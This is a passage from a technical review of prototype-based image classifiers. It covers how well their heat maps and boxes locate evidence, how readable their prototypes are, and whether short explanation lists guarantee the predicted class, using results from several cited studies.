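*Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) compares the enlarged map with two alternatives that trace the similarity score back through the encoder. The first, SmoothGrad, measures how much the score changes when each pixel is changed slightly, and averages the result over noisy copies of the picture. The second, prototypical relevance propagation, comes from *This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021).

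Relevance propagation first assigns the whole similarity score to the best-matching cell. It divides the score among the numbers in that cell's vector, giving larger shares to those closest to the prototype's numbers, and then passes the shares back through the layers. In the basic rule, if a unit's total input is z and a unit in the layer below supplies z₁ of it, the lower unit gets z₁/z of the upper unit's share. The shares that reach the pixels form the map.

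For each map, Xu-Darme and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked pixels in steps of 0.1% of the image, up to 2%, and recomputed the similarity at the same cell. If a map picks out the right pixels, the similarity should fall quickly. They used the standard bird photographs and photographs of 196 car models. The table converts their test-image results into the average share of similarity that remained during deletion, so lower is better.

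| Network and encoder | Images | Enlarged map | SmoothGrad | Relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | Birds | 95.0% | 82.0% | 65.0% |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | Cars | 90.5% | 84.0% | 71.0% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | Cars | 88.0% | 70.5% | 68.0% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | Cropped birds | 71.0% | 66.0% | 60.5% |
| ProtoPNet, VGG19 | Cropped birds | 74.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% |

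In ProtoTree's bird photographs, deleting the pixels ranked highest in the enlarged map barely affected the match. The methods differ much less on photographs cropped to the bird, probably because the bird fills the picture and even a misplaced patch tends to land on it.

Xu-Darme and colleagues extended the deletion to 10% of the image, using relevance propagation to rank the pixels. The similarity of ProtoPNet's ResNet-50 prototypes fell below a fifth of its original value before 2% of the image was deleted. The same drop took about 7% for ProtoTree and for ProtoPNet with VGG19, which they take as a sign that a larger area influences the score in those models. Even 7% of the image is far less than the full receptive field, which supports the idea of a local match, but deletion shows only that these pixels are necessary, and pixels elsewhere could still change the score.

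### Changing only the pixels outside the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For every bird test photograph, they took the prototype with the strongest match and drew its box, using the top 10% of pixels instead of 5%. They then used an optimisation procedure to search for changes, made only outside the box, that would weaken the match. If the box contained everything the match depended on, changes outside it would have no effect on the match.

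They measured how far the box moved as one minus the ratio of the old and new boxes' overlap to the total area the two cover. They also recorded the relative drop in similarity, the number of additional wrong-class prototypes that now scored higher, and the accuracy. All four networks used a ResNet-34 encoder. ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes, and TesNet measures similarity by projecting a cell's vector onto the prototype.

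| Network | Change in box | Drop in similarity | Wrong-class prototypes that overtook | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% | 75.8% |

Changes outside the box weakened ProtoPNet's strongest match by almost a quarter and lowered its accuracy by 8 points. About three quarters of the similarity remained, even though the changes were deliberately chosen to reduce it. Like the results from Hoffmann and colleagues' noise, these figures show what the match can depend on, but they don't measure how often a box misleads.

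The size of the receptive field explains only part of the drop in similarity. When Sacha and colleagues gave ProtoPNet a VGG16 encoder, the drop shrank from 23.7% to 7.0%, which they attribute to VGG's narrower field. But TesNet's similarity dropped only 3.4% with the same ResNet-34 encoder as ProtoPNet. Removing TesNet's special training terms made little difference, so Sacha and colleagues suspect that its similarity function makes it more robust. ProtoPNet's steep similarity score may magnify small shifts in the vector.

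### False bias and hidden bias

A misplaced box can make a sound classifier look biased. Xu-Darme and colleagues compared the highlighted pixels with outlines of the birds, and counted a patch as background if less than 5% of it fell on the bird. With ProtoTree's own enlargement, 35.4% of the prototypes and 51.9% of the matching patches in test images were background. With relevance propagation, both figures were 0.5%, which amounts to one prototype. A developer who looked at the pictures made with ProtoTree's enlargement might have rejected the model in the belief that it recognised birds by their background.

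The 5% threshold is lenient, though. A patch that is 90% branch and 10% bird passes, so the 0.5% doesn't mean that the other prototypes ignore the background. The result also depends on the method. With SmoothGrad, 8.7% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 14.5% of its test patches counted as background. Some of the bias seems to be real, since 10.0% of ProtoPNet's VGG19 prototypes still fell in the background with relevance propagation.

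The opposite error, in which the picture fails to show a bias the model has, is more dangerous. Gautam and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on five classes of traffic sign after adding a yellow square, like a sticky note, to every stop sign in the training set. The network recognised 100% of test stop signs with the square but 6.5% of those without it, so it had learned to rely on the square.

None of the ten stop-sign prototypes plainly showed the square, but the heat maps for two of them seemed to include part of it. Removing those two reduced accuracy on marked signs to 21.6%, so most of the problem seemed to be gone. Gautam and colleagues then refitted the final layer's weights without changing the other eight prototypes. Accuracy on marked signs rose to 88.8%, while accuracy on clean signs stayed at 38.2%. The remaining prototypes therefore also responded to the square, although their heat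 maps highlighted other places.

When only half of the training stop signs carried the square, the enlarged maps again linked two prototypes to the square. With those two removed, the network still recognised 100% of marked signs. Relevance propagation showed that all ten prototypes responded to the square, some strongly and some weakly.

The same thing happened when Gautam and colleagues deliberately sabotaged the training data by putting the square on 15% of the stop signs and labelling these as speed limits. The network then recognised only 1.0% of marked stop signs. The enlarged maps suggested that a single speed-limit prototype was causing the errors, but removing it raised the figure to just 6.5%, and refitting the final layer lowered it to 2.5%. An engineer who trusted the maps would have removed that prototype and assumed that the car was safe.

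### Better maps of the same network

Relevance propagation is the easiest repair to adopt because it leaves the classifier, and therefore its accuracy, unchanged. However, in Xu-Darme and colleagues' test, it took about 1.4 times as long to compute as SmoothGrad with ten noisy copies. Gautam and colleagues also used relevance propagation maps to sort the stop-sign images automatically into marked and clean groups. Two of their clustering methods were at least 94% accurate in every scenario, so a team could remove the marked images and retrain.

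Relevance propagation isn't reliably better than enlargement, however. Carmichael and colleagues started from a random image, added the real pixels back in the order each map ranked them, and recorded how many it took to restore the original similarity. With a shortened ResNet-18 encoder, relevance propagation needed 25.4% of the pixels and the enlarged map 96.8%. With a shortened ResNet-50, relevance propagation needed 100% and the enlarged map 97.8%, and over the whole test relevance propagation recovered less of the similarity. The method therefore needs checking for each encoder, though the result doesn't refute the earlier tests on ordinary ProtoPNets, because Carmichael and colleagues used networks they had designed themselves.

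A more basic objection is that relevance propagation is a post-hoc saliency method, which self-explaining classifiers are supposed to make unnecessary. As Rudin objected, even a perfect saliency map would show which pixels mattered but not how the network used them.

### Smaller receptive fields

Another fix is to limit which pixels each cell can depend on. PixPNet, Carmichael and colleagues' own network, uses an encoder that stops at an earlier layer, and an algorithm computes the exact receptive field of every cell. The box is the receptive field of the best-matching cell, so no pixel outside it can affect that cell's vector.

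Smaller receptive fields usually lower accuracy. On uncropped bird photographs, versions of PixPNet with VGG encoders scored 72.9% with an average field of 8% of the image, 77.1% with 23%, and 80.1% with 70%. The smaller fields come from shallower networks, so part of the loss may be due to the missing layers. Carmichael and colleagues call PixPNet the only such network that truly localises object parts and say it does so without sacrificing accuracy, but no single version quite supports both claims. The version that scored 80.1% has a field too large to isolate a part of a bird, while the version with a field of about 10%, or roughly 70 × 70 pixels, scored 75.3%.

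Comparisons between PixPNet and older networks are also uneven. Carmichael and colleagues list ProtoPNet's accuracy as 80.2%, but this was measured on cropped photographs. They found that ProtoPNet's published code lets test-set accuracy influence training, which can inflate the reported score. PixPNet uses a separate validation set instead.

Djoumessi and colleagues went further with Proto-BagNet, a network for finding drusen (fatty deposits under the retina) in eye scans. Its encoder has a receptive field of 33 × 33 pixels, or 0.4% of a 496 × 496 scan. For each prototype, the network averages the five best matches instead of using only the best, since evidence of disease may be spread across the scan.

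To test the explanations, the researchers masked everything in each test scan except the patches the network had listed as its best matches. The AUC, a measure of how well the scores separate diseased from healthy scans, was almost the same for the masked scans (0.9918) as for the full ones (0.9916). An ophthalmologist could also describe what each of the five disease prototypes showed without seeing the rest of the scan.

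Proto-BagNet was 96.8% accurate on the test set, compared with 99.8% for ProtoPNet. Of the 248 test scans with drusen, it found 94.0% and ProtoPNet found 99.6%, which is about 15 missed cases instead of one. The small field is probably not the main reason for the lower accuracy, because a similar encoder without prototypes reached 98.8%. Djoumessi and colleagues say that some of their other changes, including the training terms that keep the prototypes distinct and the maps sparse, conflict with the goal of accuracy. Drusen also suit the method because they fit inside a 33-pixel patch, but the method might not suit a disease that shows in the overall shape of an organ.

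A small receptive field doesn't help locate a prototype if the box around it is drawn the same way. When Djoumessi and colleagues applied ProtoPNet's top-5% rule to Proto-BagNet's maps, the box still enclosed almost the whole retina.

### Masking and cropping

Sacha and colleagues kept the large receptive field and trained the network to rely on it less. They covered random rectangles with grey or noise in half of the training images. They also passed each image through the network a second time, with everything outside a prototype's highlighted region masked, and penalised any difference between the two similarity maps. For ProtoPNet, this reduced the drop in similarity from 23.7% to 1.7%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs barely changed, from 76.4% to 76.5%. The second pass made training about 40% longer.

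That is a much better trade-off than with the smaller encoders, but unlike with them, pixels outside the box can still affect the vector. A different kind of change to those pixels might also have more effect than the one in the benchmark. The method hardly helped ProtoPool, whose drop in similarity went from 11.2% to 8.4%.

*ProtoMask* (Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues, 2025) crops the image before the encoder receives it. A segmentation network outlines regions, and ProtoMask crops a rectangle around each of the largest. With SAM2 as the segmentation network, it makes 11 crops per bird photograph. The encoder turns each crop into a single vector, so nothing outside the crop can affect that vector. Relevance propagation can then show which pixels mattered within the crop.

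On birds, ProtoMask reached 73.0%, compared with 68.6% for ProtoPNet and 74.4% for PIP-Net, all with ResNet-50. Meinert and colleagues warn that they did not tune the training for each model, so these differences are only a rough guide. The choice of segmentation network had a larger effect, with ProtoMask's accuracy falling to 60.1% when it used SLIT. Neither segmentation network outlined the same parts consistently across photographs of one species, which makes it harder for a prototype to represent one body part. Cropping limits where a match can come from, but the segmentation network, which is itself unreadable, determines which crops are available.

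## Prototypes that people cannot read

Even when a prototype's patch is in the right place, readers may not be able to tell which feature it represents. A box around a bird's breast might stand for its colour, its streaks or the curve of the body, and in another photograph the same prototype might match a wing. Elhadri and colleagues conclude from their survey that the main open problem for prototype networks is the quality and number of their prototypes.

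### What can be wrong with a prototype

Their taxonomy includes everything from slow training to poor user interfaces, but four of its faults concern what a prototype stands for.

Some prototypes show the background, like the branch in the worked example. Elhadri and colleagues show another such prototype from a PIP-Net for skin lesions. This prototype matches coloured patches that occur only beside benign lesions.

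Other prototypes each match several different things. *PIP Net* illustrates how this can happen with clip-art pictures of two children, who are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog and sad otherwise. A network could classify every picture correctly with a single prototype that matches both suns and dogs. ProtoPNet's training encourages this because it is based on the assumption that images of one class share the same prototypes. The risk is greater when the network has few prototypes.

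Duplicate prototypes are a third fault. Nauta and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on birds and compared the ten prototypes within each species, 9,000 pairs in all. In 63 pairs the two vectors were identical, and in another 93 they were so close that the patches looked alike. Two identical prototypes always have the same similarity s, so with weights w₁ and w₂ they contribute w₁s + w₂s = (w₁ + w₂)s, the same as one prototype with the combined weight. Merging them would not change the prediction, but while they are separate the reader sees the same piece of evidence twice.

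Finally, a reader may see a patch clearly and still not know which of its properties matters for the match. One prototype in the same ProtoPNet shows a bird's red, webbed feet. A reader would probably expect it to match other webbed feet, but it mostly matches red ones.

### Purity, consistency and stability

Researchers can measure some of these faults automatically if people have marked the body parts in the photographs. CUB-200-2011 gives the positions of 15 parts, such as the back, breast, eyes and legs.

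*PIP Net* measures purity. For each prototype, it takes the ten images with the highest similarity and checks which body parts have their centre inside the matching patch of 32 × 32 pixels:

purity = (number of patches that contain the most frequent part) / 10.

If seven patches contain a beak and the other three a wing, the prototype's purity is 0.7. The network's purity is the average over all the prototypes it uses.

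*Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* introduced two more measures, which use every test photograph of the prototype's own species. Both centre a box of 72 × 72 pixels on the best match and list the body parts inside it. A prototype is consistent if at least one part appears in the box in 80% or more of the photographs, and

consistency score = consistent prototypes / all prototypes.

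Suppose a network has two prototypes and 25 test photographs for each. The first prototype's box contains the eye in 21 photographs, or 84%, so it is consistent. The second prototype's box contains the tail more often than any other part, but only in 15 photographs, or 60%, so it is not consistent. The network's consistency score is 50% because one of its two prototypes is consistent.

For stability, the test adds random noise to each photograph and checks whether the box still contains exactly the same parts:

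stability score = average over prototypes of (photographs with unchanged parts / all photographs).

If the parts stay the same in 20 of the 25 photographs for the first prototype and in 10 for the second, the stability score is (0.8 + 0.4) / 2 = 60%.

The table shows results on the bird photographs. The last three columns are for networks with a ResNet-34 encoder. EvalProtoPNet is later work's name for the network proposed alongside the consistency and stability scores.

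| Network | Purity | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 0.14 | 10.0% | 21.6% | 70.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 0.46 | 15.1% | 53.8% | 79.2% |
| ProtoPool | 0.36 | 32.4% | 57.6% | 80.3% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | – | 39.9% | 57.0% | 81.1% |
| TesNet | – | 53.3% | 65.4% | 82.8% |
| EvalProtoPNet | – | 70.6% | 72.1% | 84.0% |

About 85% of ProtoPNet's prototypes failed the consistency test, and with four other encoders, 68% to 79% failed. So most of its prototypes don't represent a single body part, even within one species.

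EvalProtoPNet has two new components. One keeps the encoder's late layers spatially aligned with its early ones, and the other lets each prototype add points only to its own species. But most of its improvement over ProtoPNet came from simpler changes. Without either component, a different similarity function, a training term that keeps a species' prototypes apart, and new training settings raised consistency from 15.1% to 52.9%.

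Purity and consistency don't always rank models the same way. ProtoPool has lower purity than ProtoPNet but twice its consistency. Both the encoders and the tests differ. Purity uses the ten best matches from any species, while consistency uses all the photographs of one species. The consistency box also covers about 10% of the picture, against 2% for the purity patch, so it can contain several neighbouring parts.

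All three measures record where a prototype matches, but not which property it matches there. A prototype that always lands on the beak has perfect purity, whether it depends on the beak's colour or its shape. *PIP Net* mentions prototypes for "anything bright blue". A reader would understand such a prototype at once, but its purity can be low because many body parts can be blue. The measures also rely on the patch's position to show where the evidence is, although the evidence may lie elsewhere in the picture.

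### Finding out which property matters

To find out what a prototype responds to, Nauta and colleagues altered one property of a photograph at a time and recorded the change in similarity. They shifted the hue, blended the picture with a grey copy to weaken the saturation, reduced the contrast, warped the shapes with a wave pattern, and smoothed away fine texture. For each prototype and photograph, the importance of a property is

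importance = similarity before − similarity after,

measured at the same place in the picture. If the head prototype scores 4.0 on a photograph and 1.5 after the hue shift, hue has an importance of 2.5.

Changing the hue hardly affects the score of a photograph that contains no matching head, so a plain average over all photographs would understate the importance of hue. Nauta and colleagues therefore weight each photograph by its original similarity score. Suppose the hue shift lowers one photograph's score from 4.0 to 1.5 and leaves a second photograph's score at 0.5. The plain average of the drops is 1.25, but the weighted average is (4.0 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 0) / 4.5, or about 2.2.

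This method showed that the prototype with red, webbed feet depends mainly on hue, while a prototype centred on a red eye depends little on it. The eye prototype closely matched birds with black eyes and seems to stand for the dark and light stripes around the eye. A patch from a spotted catbird matched because of its dotted pattern, though a person might read the patch as "green".

The method can correct a reader's guess about a prototype, but it does not make the network more readable. Smoothing the texture can slightly alter shapes, so the five properties are not fully separate. Different photographs can match the same prototype for different reasons, which the weighted average hides. Nauta and colleagues adjusted the strength of each alteration so that all five moved the encoder's output by the same average distance, which means that a property to which the encoder is very sensitive gets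 a milder alteration. The scores are therefore better for comparing prototypes than for deciding whether the network as a whole relies more on colour or on shape.

LucidPPN builds part of this separation into the classifier by giving colour its own branch, but Elhadri and colleagues object that it leaves the meaning of shape and texture unexplained. With the same encoder, LucidPPN is less accurate than PIP-Net on birds (81.5% against 84.3%) but more accurate on cars (91.6% against 88.2%), according to *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026). An ordinary network with that encoder reaches 88.4% on birds and 92.4% on cars.

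Another approach is to show several patches for each prototype instead of one. This helps rule out some readings, but the user still has to guess what the patches have in common.

### Training on two views of the same image

PIP-Net's training is designed to prevent mixed prototypes. For each grid cell, the encoder produces one number per prototype, and these numbers add up to 1. They work like probabilities that the patch belongs to each prototype. Ideally, one number is 1 and the rest are 0.

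The first training stage uses no class labels. The procedure makes two altered versions of each image, choosing alterations that leave it looking much the same to a person. If z′ and z″ are the lists of numbers for the same patch in the two versions, the loss for that patch is

−log(z′ · z″).

If both versions assign the patch entirely to the same prototype, the product is 1 and the loss is 0. With two prototypes and the lists (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), the product is 0.74 and the loss is about 0.30. If both lists are (0.5, 0.5), the two versions agree perfectly but the loss is still 0.69, because it penalises splitting a patch between prototypes as well as disagreement between the versions.

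The encoder could reduce this loss to zero by assigning every patch of every image to one prototype. A second loss term prevents this by requiring each prototype to appear at least once in every batch of training images. After ten passes through the data, training adds the class labels and the final layer, and continues for another 60 passes with both earlier loss terms.

With a ConvNeXt encoder, PIP-Net's purity on birds was 0.93, twice ProtoPNet's 0.46. This version of PIP-Net used 495 prototypes instead of 2,000, and only about four of them counted towards the predicted species in a typical photograph. With a ResNet encoder, PIP-Net's purity was 0.65.

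The two views don't explain all of this. After the first stage alone, purity was 0.60 with ConvNeXt and 0.29 with ResNet, which is lower than ProtoPNet's. Purity then rose considerably with training on the class labels. This training may have helped the encoder tell body parts apart, or the final layer may have stopped using many of the impure prototypes.

The size of the grid also matters. PIP-Net's designers enlarged it from 7 × 7 to 26 × 26 cells for ConvNeXt, which lets the network place patches more precisely. When Janusz and colleagues tested PIP-Net on a 7 × 7 grid, its purity was only 0.34. They also limited how much of the encoder could adapt, and their description is inconsistent about whether its last stage stayed fixed, so the grid may not explain the whole drop. Still, the purity of 0.93 seems specific to a particular set-up rather than a general result of two-view training.

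A prototype can have high purity and still be irrelevant, like the easily recognised coloured patches that a PIP-Net learned in the skin-lesion example. In such a case, a readable prototype is useful mainly because it lets a doctor notice the problem. PIP-Net also records only whether a prototype is present, so it cannot use how often it appears.

### Features from foundation models

More recent designs start with a better encoder. Foundation models such as DINOv2 learn general visual features from large image collections without class labels, and these features tend to group image patches by object part. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) turns these groups directly into prototypes.

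The method first keeps the encoder fixed and discards patches that seem to belong to the background. For each species, it assigns every remaining patch vector to one of several clusters, keeping the clusters roughly equal in size. Each prototype is the average of its cluster. The prototypes then stay fixed while a few new layers in the encoder learn to separate the species, and an extra training term keeps each patch close to its assigned prototype.

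Zhu and colleagues also introduce a measure for duplicate prototypes, called distinctiveness. They draw a box for each of a species' prototypes and, for every pair of boxes, divide the area of overlap by the total area the two boxes cover. Distinctiveness is one minus the average of these ratios. If three pairs have ratios of 0.8, 0.1 and 0, the average is 0.3 and the distinctiveness is 70%.

The table compares several networks on birds, all with a DINOv2 encoder and five prototypes per species.

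| Network | Consistency | Stability | Distinctiveness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 1.3% | 63.8% | 12.0% | 88.2% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 2.8% | 80.4% | 10.3% | 88.1% |
| ProtoPool | 29.3% | 57.5% | 89.6% | 89.9% |
| TesNet | 58.6% | 74.6% | 81.9% | 90.4% |
| EvalProtoPNet | 67.8% | 74.4% | 72.1% | 90.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 66.4% | 83.0% | 94.5% | 90.8% |

ProtoPNet was 88.2% accurate with almost no consistent prototypes. This is hard to reconcile with the claim, made in the paper that introduced the consistency score, that accuracy and consistency rise together. They did rise together in that paper's tests on older encoders. With DINOv2, the most accurate network in the table beats ProtoPNet by 65 points on consistency but by less than three on accuracy. A strong encoder apparently lets the classifier be accurate regardless of what its prototypes show.

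The stability scores of the first two networks are surprisingly good, probably because of how the formula treats boxes on the background. Such a box contains no marked body parts. If it still contains none after noise is added, the formula counts the prototype as stable, even if the box has moved. Zhu and colleagues' heat maps show that ProtoPNet's strongest matches with this encoder mostly fall outside the bird. A good stability score therefore means little unless the consistency score is also good.

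Zhu and colleagues' own network matches EvalProtoPNet on consistency, and its main improvement is in distinctiveness. A third of its prototypes still fail the 80% test. The equal cluster sizes may be partly responsible. An eye covers far fewer patches than a wing, so a cluster may have to combine small parts or split a large one.

Training without the step that discards the background reduced consistency to 28.4% and accuracy to 64.3%. Training without only the term that holds patches close to their prototypes reduced consistency from 66.4% to 55.6%, but accuracy hardly changed, from 91.0% to 90.8%. Training for accuracy alone therefore made the prototypes less readable.

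Janusz and colleagues' ProtoQuant also keeps a ready-made encoder fixed. It learns a codebook, a limited set of vectors that represent the patches in the training images as closely as possible, and uses them as prototypes. The final layer has no negative weights. On birds, ProtoQuant reached 87.6% accuracy, close to the 88.4% of the ordinary network with the same ConvNeXt encoder.

ProtoQuant's matches are more robust than ProtoPNet's. In the test that changes only pixels outside the box, its similarity dropped by 6.8% with ConvNeXt and by 0.07% with a vision transformer, compared with 23.7% for ProtoPNet. But its prototypes seem no easier to read, since their purity was 0.47, almost the same as ProtoPNet's 0.46 seven years earlier.

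### How much an unreadable prototype matters

An unreadable prototype with a tiny weight is a smaller problem than one that decides the class. Because the final layer is a sum, anyone can calculate how much a prototype contributes to one prediction. If its similarity is s and its weights for classes A and B are w_A and w_B, removing it changes A's lead over B by

(w_A − w_B) × s.

For the branch in the worked example, this comes to (0.5 − 0) × 3.0 = 1.5 points. Without the branch, A scores 4.0 and B still scores 3.5. A is still the predicted class, but its lead falls from 2.0 to 0.5 and its probability from 88% to 62%. Someone who checked only whether the class changes would conclude that the branch doesn't matter, even though it supplies three quarters of A's lead.

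Removing the branch could easily change the class for another photograph. If the head scored 3.3 instead of 4.0, A would win 4.8 to 3.5 with the branch and lose 3.3 to 3.5 without it. A fair assessment therefore covers many photographs and reports both how often the class changes and how much of the lead disappears.

Duplicate prototypes have to be removed together. If the network had two identical branch prototypes, each worth 0.75 points, removing only one would leave a lead of 1.25 and make the branch seem half as important as it is.

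The comparison with zero can also mislead. Suppose the branch prototype scores 2.5 on an average photograph because most birds sit on something similar. It then gives A 1.25 points in a typical photograph of any species, so only 0.25 of the 1.5 points here reflect anything special about this photograph. Most of the branch's contribution would be a fixed bonus for A, which is a different fault from using the branch as evidence.

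This calculation is exact for the prototype's score, but it doesn't measure the influence of the branch itself. The encoder's receptive field may cover the whole picture, so the head's 4.0 points could also depend on the branch. To check this, a tester would have to paint out the branch and rerun the entire network.

### Removing a prototype after training

Deleting the branch prototype leaves a classifier that still differs from one that never learned it, because the encoder and the other prototypes developed alongside it. Training could reduce the cluster loss by moving patches with branches towards that prototype, and the encoder keeps any resulting changes. The remaining weights were also fitted to work with the points from the branch prototype.

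In the traffic-sign experiment, for example, refitting the final layer brought the dependence on the yellow square back through the remaining prototypes.

Janusz and colleagues found that information can be spread over many prototypes. When they kept only the ten prototypes with the highest weights for each bird species, ProtoQuant's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 67.2%. Further training of the reduced network raised it to 86.1%, so the remaining prototypes could largely make up for those removed. But if someone removes a prototype because it is misleading, the others may take over the misleading part too.

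*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* supports the same conclusion with the opposite kind of edit. Its method, Proto-RSet, searches for alternative models of nearly equal accuracy that satisfy a user's request, such as giving a certain prototype a meaningful role. When the researchers required such a role for randomly chosen prototypes, test accuracy stayed steady in every case, but raising a prototype's weight by hand reduced it sharply. If random prototypes can take a larger role without reducing accuracy, the ones that appear in an explanation are probably not the only ones that could support the prediction.

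ProtoPDebug removes prototypes more thoroughly. People flag prototypes that show something irrelevant, and the network then trains again with an added loss term that penalises relearning them. This changes the encoder as well as the final layer, so the result is closer to a network that never learned the branch. But the penalty covers only the prototypes people flagged. Elhadri and colleagues note that reviewers find it hard to judge prototypes that mix several concepts, so the method works worst on the least readable ones.

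Human advice can also be wrong. Accuracy can fall if people reject a useful feature, such as a habitat that distinguishes two similar birds. A malicious reviewer could also corrupt the model.

Training a new network on photographs without the misleading background avoids carrying over anything from the old prototype. However, separate training runs produce different prototypes, so people would have to inspect the whole set again.

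## From prototype scores to the prediction

ProtoPNet's final layer adds up points from every prototype, 2,000 of them in the bird model, but the user sees only a few. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual display as the k prototypes with the highest similarity, with k chosen in advance. Such a display can be entirely accurate even when the prototypes it leaves out determine the predicted class.

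PIP-Net shortens the list differently, showing only the prototypes whose weight for the predicted class exceeds a threshold, as *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) explains. Researchers often evaluate only the short list too. Schlinge and colleagues, for example, measured prototype quality using the five most similar prototypes in each image because users see only a few. This leaves the other prototypes in the sum unchecked.

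### What a short list leaves open

In the worked example, the similarities were 4.0 for the head, 3.0 for the branch, 2.0 for the wing and 1.5 for the tail, and species A won by 5.5 points to 3.5. Suppose the display shows only the head and the branch. Because the display picks the highest similarities, the user knows that those for the wing and the tail are each between 0 and 3.0. Both have a weight of 1.0 for species B, so B could have up to 6.0 points, which would beat A's 5.5.

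| Prototypes shown | Highest possible hidden similarity | A's score | B's highest possible score | Must A win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 4.0 | at least 4.0 | 8.0 | No |
| Head, branch | 3.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | No |
| Head, branch, wing | 2.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | Yes |

After two prototypes, the user has seen all the evidence for A and none for B. The wing is evidence for B, but seeing it settles the prediction because it limits the tail to 2.0.

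Soria and colleagues give a similar example with penguins. A network with five prototypes classifies a bird as a royal penguin by 115 points to 47, and the display shows only the strongest match, a royal penguin's beak with a similarity of 8. But another image could have the same beak score and also match two emperor penguin prototypes at 6 and 7. The network would classify that image as an emperor penguin by 137 to 115, but the display would still show the royal penguin's beak. In this small network, also showing the original image's second-strongest match, which has a similarity of 3, would have been enough to establish the prediction. No hidden prototype could then exceed 3, so the royal penguin would win by at least 14 points.

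### Explanations that guarantee the class

Soria and colleagues define an abductive latent explanation as a set of facts about an image's latent representation that guarantees the predicted class. If E is the set of facts and c is the predicted class, then

for every image x: if the facts in E hold for x, the network assigns x to class c.

The idea comes from formal explainability, where researchers look for parts of an input that are provably sufficient for the output. For image classifiers, those parts are usually pixels. Proving that a set of pixels is sufficient takes a lot of computation, and people learn little from a list of pixels. Similarities to prototypes are easier to discuss, and the calculation that turns them into a class is simple enough to check directly.

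The simpler of their two algorithms extends the usual display until it guarantees the class:

1. Sort the prototypes by similarity and start with an empty list.
2. Add the next prototype. Every prototype still off the list must have a similarity between 0 and the lowest one on it.
3. For each rival class, work out the worst case for the predicted class. An unlisted prototype takes the highest possible similarity if it favours the rival, and 0 if it favours the predicted class.
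4. Rule out every rival that cannot win even then. If any rivals remain, go back to step 2.

A prototype favours the rival when its weight for the rival is larger than its weight for the predicted class. The predicted class c leads rival k by the sum of (wⱼc − wⱼk) × aⱼ over all prototypes, where aⱼ is the similarity of prototype j, and wⱼc and wⱼk are its weights for the two classes. In the worked example, A's worst-case lead over B is −0.5 with two prototypes listed and 1.5 with three, so the algorithm stops at three.

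The other algorithm uses facts about single grid cells, such as "this cell is 0.14 away from the head prototype". The distances between prototypes are known, so one such fact also limits the cell's distance to every other prototype. If the wing prototype is 2.0 away from the head prototype, then by the triangle inequality the cell is between 1.86 and 2.14 away from the wing prototype. Its similarity to the wing prototype is then at most 0.25.

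Several distances can narrow down the cell's position further. Each distance places the cell's vector on a sphere around a prototype, and the points where two spheres meet fit inside a smaller sphere. For example, if the two spheres have radii of 3 and 4 and their centres are 5 apart, the smaller sphere has a radius of 2.4. The algorithm adds facts until they guarantee the class, then tries removing each one and keeps only those whose removal would break the guarantee.

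### How long the guaranteed explanations are

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven image collections, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table gives the average length of the guaranteed explanations for correct and wrong predictions separately. The last two columns count facts about grid cells, using the triangle inequality.

| Images | Prototypes, correct | Prototypes, wrong | Cell facts, correct | Cell facts, wrong |
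|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 8.8 | – | 6.2 | – |
| Stanford Cars | 12.3 | 140.6 | 992 | 31,634 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 everyday classes) | 36.9 | 61.9 | 6.6 | 19.4 |
| Oxford Pets | 67.9 | 122.8 | 749 | 18,130 |
| Oxford Flowers | 193.6 | 525.5 | 395 | 974 |
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 217.0 | 352.0 | 671 | 98,000 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 everyday classes) | 867.6 | 940.8 | 277 | 394 |

On every collection except the digits, the average guaranteed explanation needed more than ten prototypes. These averages are not enough to support Soria and colleagues' conclusion that nearly all of the original ProtoPNet explanations for these models are misleading. For correctly classified cars, the average was 12.3, so ten prototypes may well be enough for many of those photographs.

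A simple case shows why the lengths differ so much. Suppose every prototype has the same weight for its own class and no weight for any other, and the ten strongest matches are the predicted class's own ten prototypes. No prototype of another class can then score higher than the weakest of those ten, so the ten are enough to establish that no other class can outscore the predicted one. The car model seems close to this case. The bird model probably differs because prototypes of other species often rank among the strongest matches, or because leftover weights between classes add up.

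The lengths may also overstate what a guarantee requires. The algorithm assumes that the hidden similarities can take any combination of values within their limits. In the worked example, B reaches 6.0 only if the wing and the tail both match at exactly 3.0 while the head and the branch stay the same, and perhaps no photograph of a bird would produce that. Ruling out impossible combinations could shorten the list, but it would require knowing which latent vectors the encoder can produce.

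In every collection where the classifier made mistakes, wrong predictions needed longer explanations than correct ones. For birds and pets, the guarantee required every possible pair of cell and prototype. Soria and colleagues also say this of flowers, but the length there was 974 pairs, far below the 16,320 available. They suggest using explanation length as a sign of uncertainty, which makes sense because a narrow win takes more facts to guarantee. But the lead over the runner-up also shows when a win is narrow and takes much less computation, and their results don't show that length adds anything to it.

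The sphere method did not improve on the triangle inequality in these tests. It needed more facts on all three collections where it finished, and it exceeded a two-day limit on some of the larger images.

### Other ways of measuring similarity

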